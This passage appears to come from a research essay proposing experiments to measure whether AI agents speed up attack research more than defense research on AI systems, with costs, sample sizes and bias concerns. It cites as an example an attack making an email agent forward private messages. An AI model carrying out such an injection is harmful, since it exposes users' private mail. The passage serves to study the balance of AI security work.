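A fair test would compare attack and defense research on the same systems. For example, one task might be to find text that makes an email agent forward private messages, and the matching task would be to change the agent so that such attacks fail while it still handles ordinary email. The test would need many such pairs, because a single pair might happen to favor one side. It could also include tasks from interpretability and alignment training to check whether any difference extends beyond security.

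Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, people with AI and AI alone on matching sets of research tasks, and using the results to compare safety with capabilities. A similar experiment on attack and defense could randomly assign qualified researchers to tasks and to working with or without AI, while agents attempted the same tasks alone. Every group would need the same amount of computing, the same access to the target and an equally good collection of earlier methods. The collection matters because Claude did much worse in *Claudini* when it started with only one earlier method.

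The experimenters would set a standard for success in advance and measure how long each group took to reach it. A defense might have to survive a fixed number of attacks from people and agents who had not helped develop it. An attack would have to work on fresh copies of the system. Experts who didn't know whether a person or an agent had done the work would check the results, and the time they spent checking would count toward the total. If the experimenters relied on the loop's own score instead, a result that wrongly passed would be counted as a fast success.

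Suppose people took 40 hours to find a successful attack and agents took 4, while people took 60 hours to build a good enough defense and agents took 20. Attack research would be 10 times faster and defense research 3 times faster, so automation would have helped attack about 3.3 times as much. Comparing speedups instead of hours reduces the effect of one task being harder than the other. The experimenters would also have to include attempts that never met the standard, because if agents failed at most defense tasks and only their successes were counted, defense would appear to speed up more than it had.

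Such a study would need roughly 40 attempts in each of four groups (people and agents, on attack and on defense) to have a good chance of detecting a twofold difference between the speed-ups, assuming completion times typically varied by a factor of about two in either direction. At 40 hours per attempt and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, the human attempts alone would cost about half a million dollars. The experimenters would have to repeat at least the agents' part with each new generation of models.

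Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could start with less effort by asking safety teams and other teams how much AI speeds up their work. Exaggeration would matter less if every team exaggerated equally. But researchers whose work is hard to check may miss an agent's mistakes and so overestimate how much it helped. The survey could therefore understate the gap between the teams.
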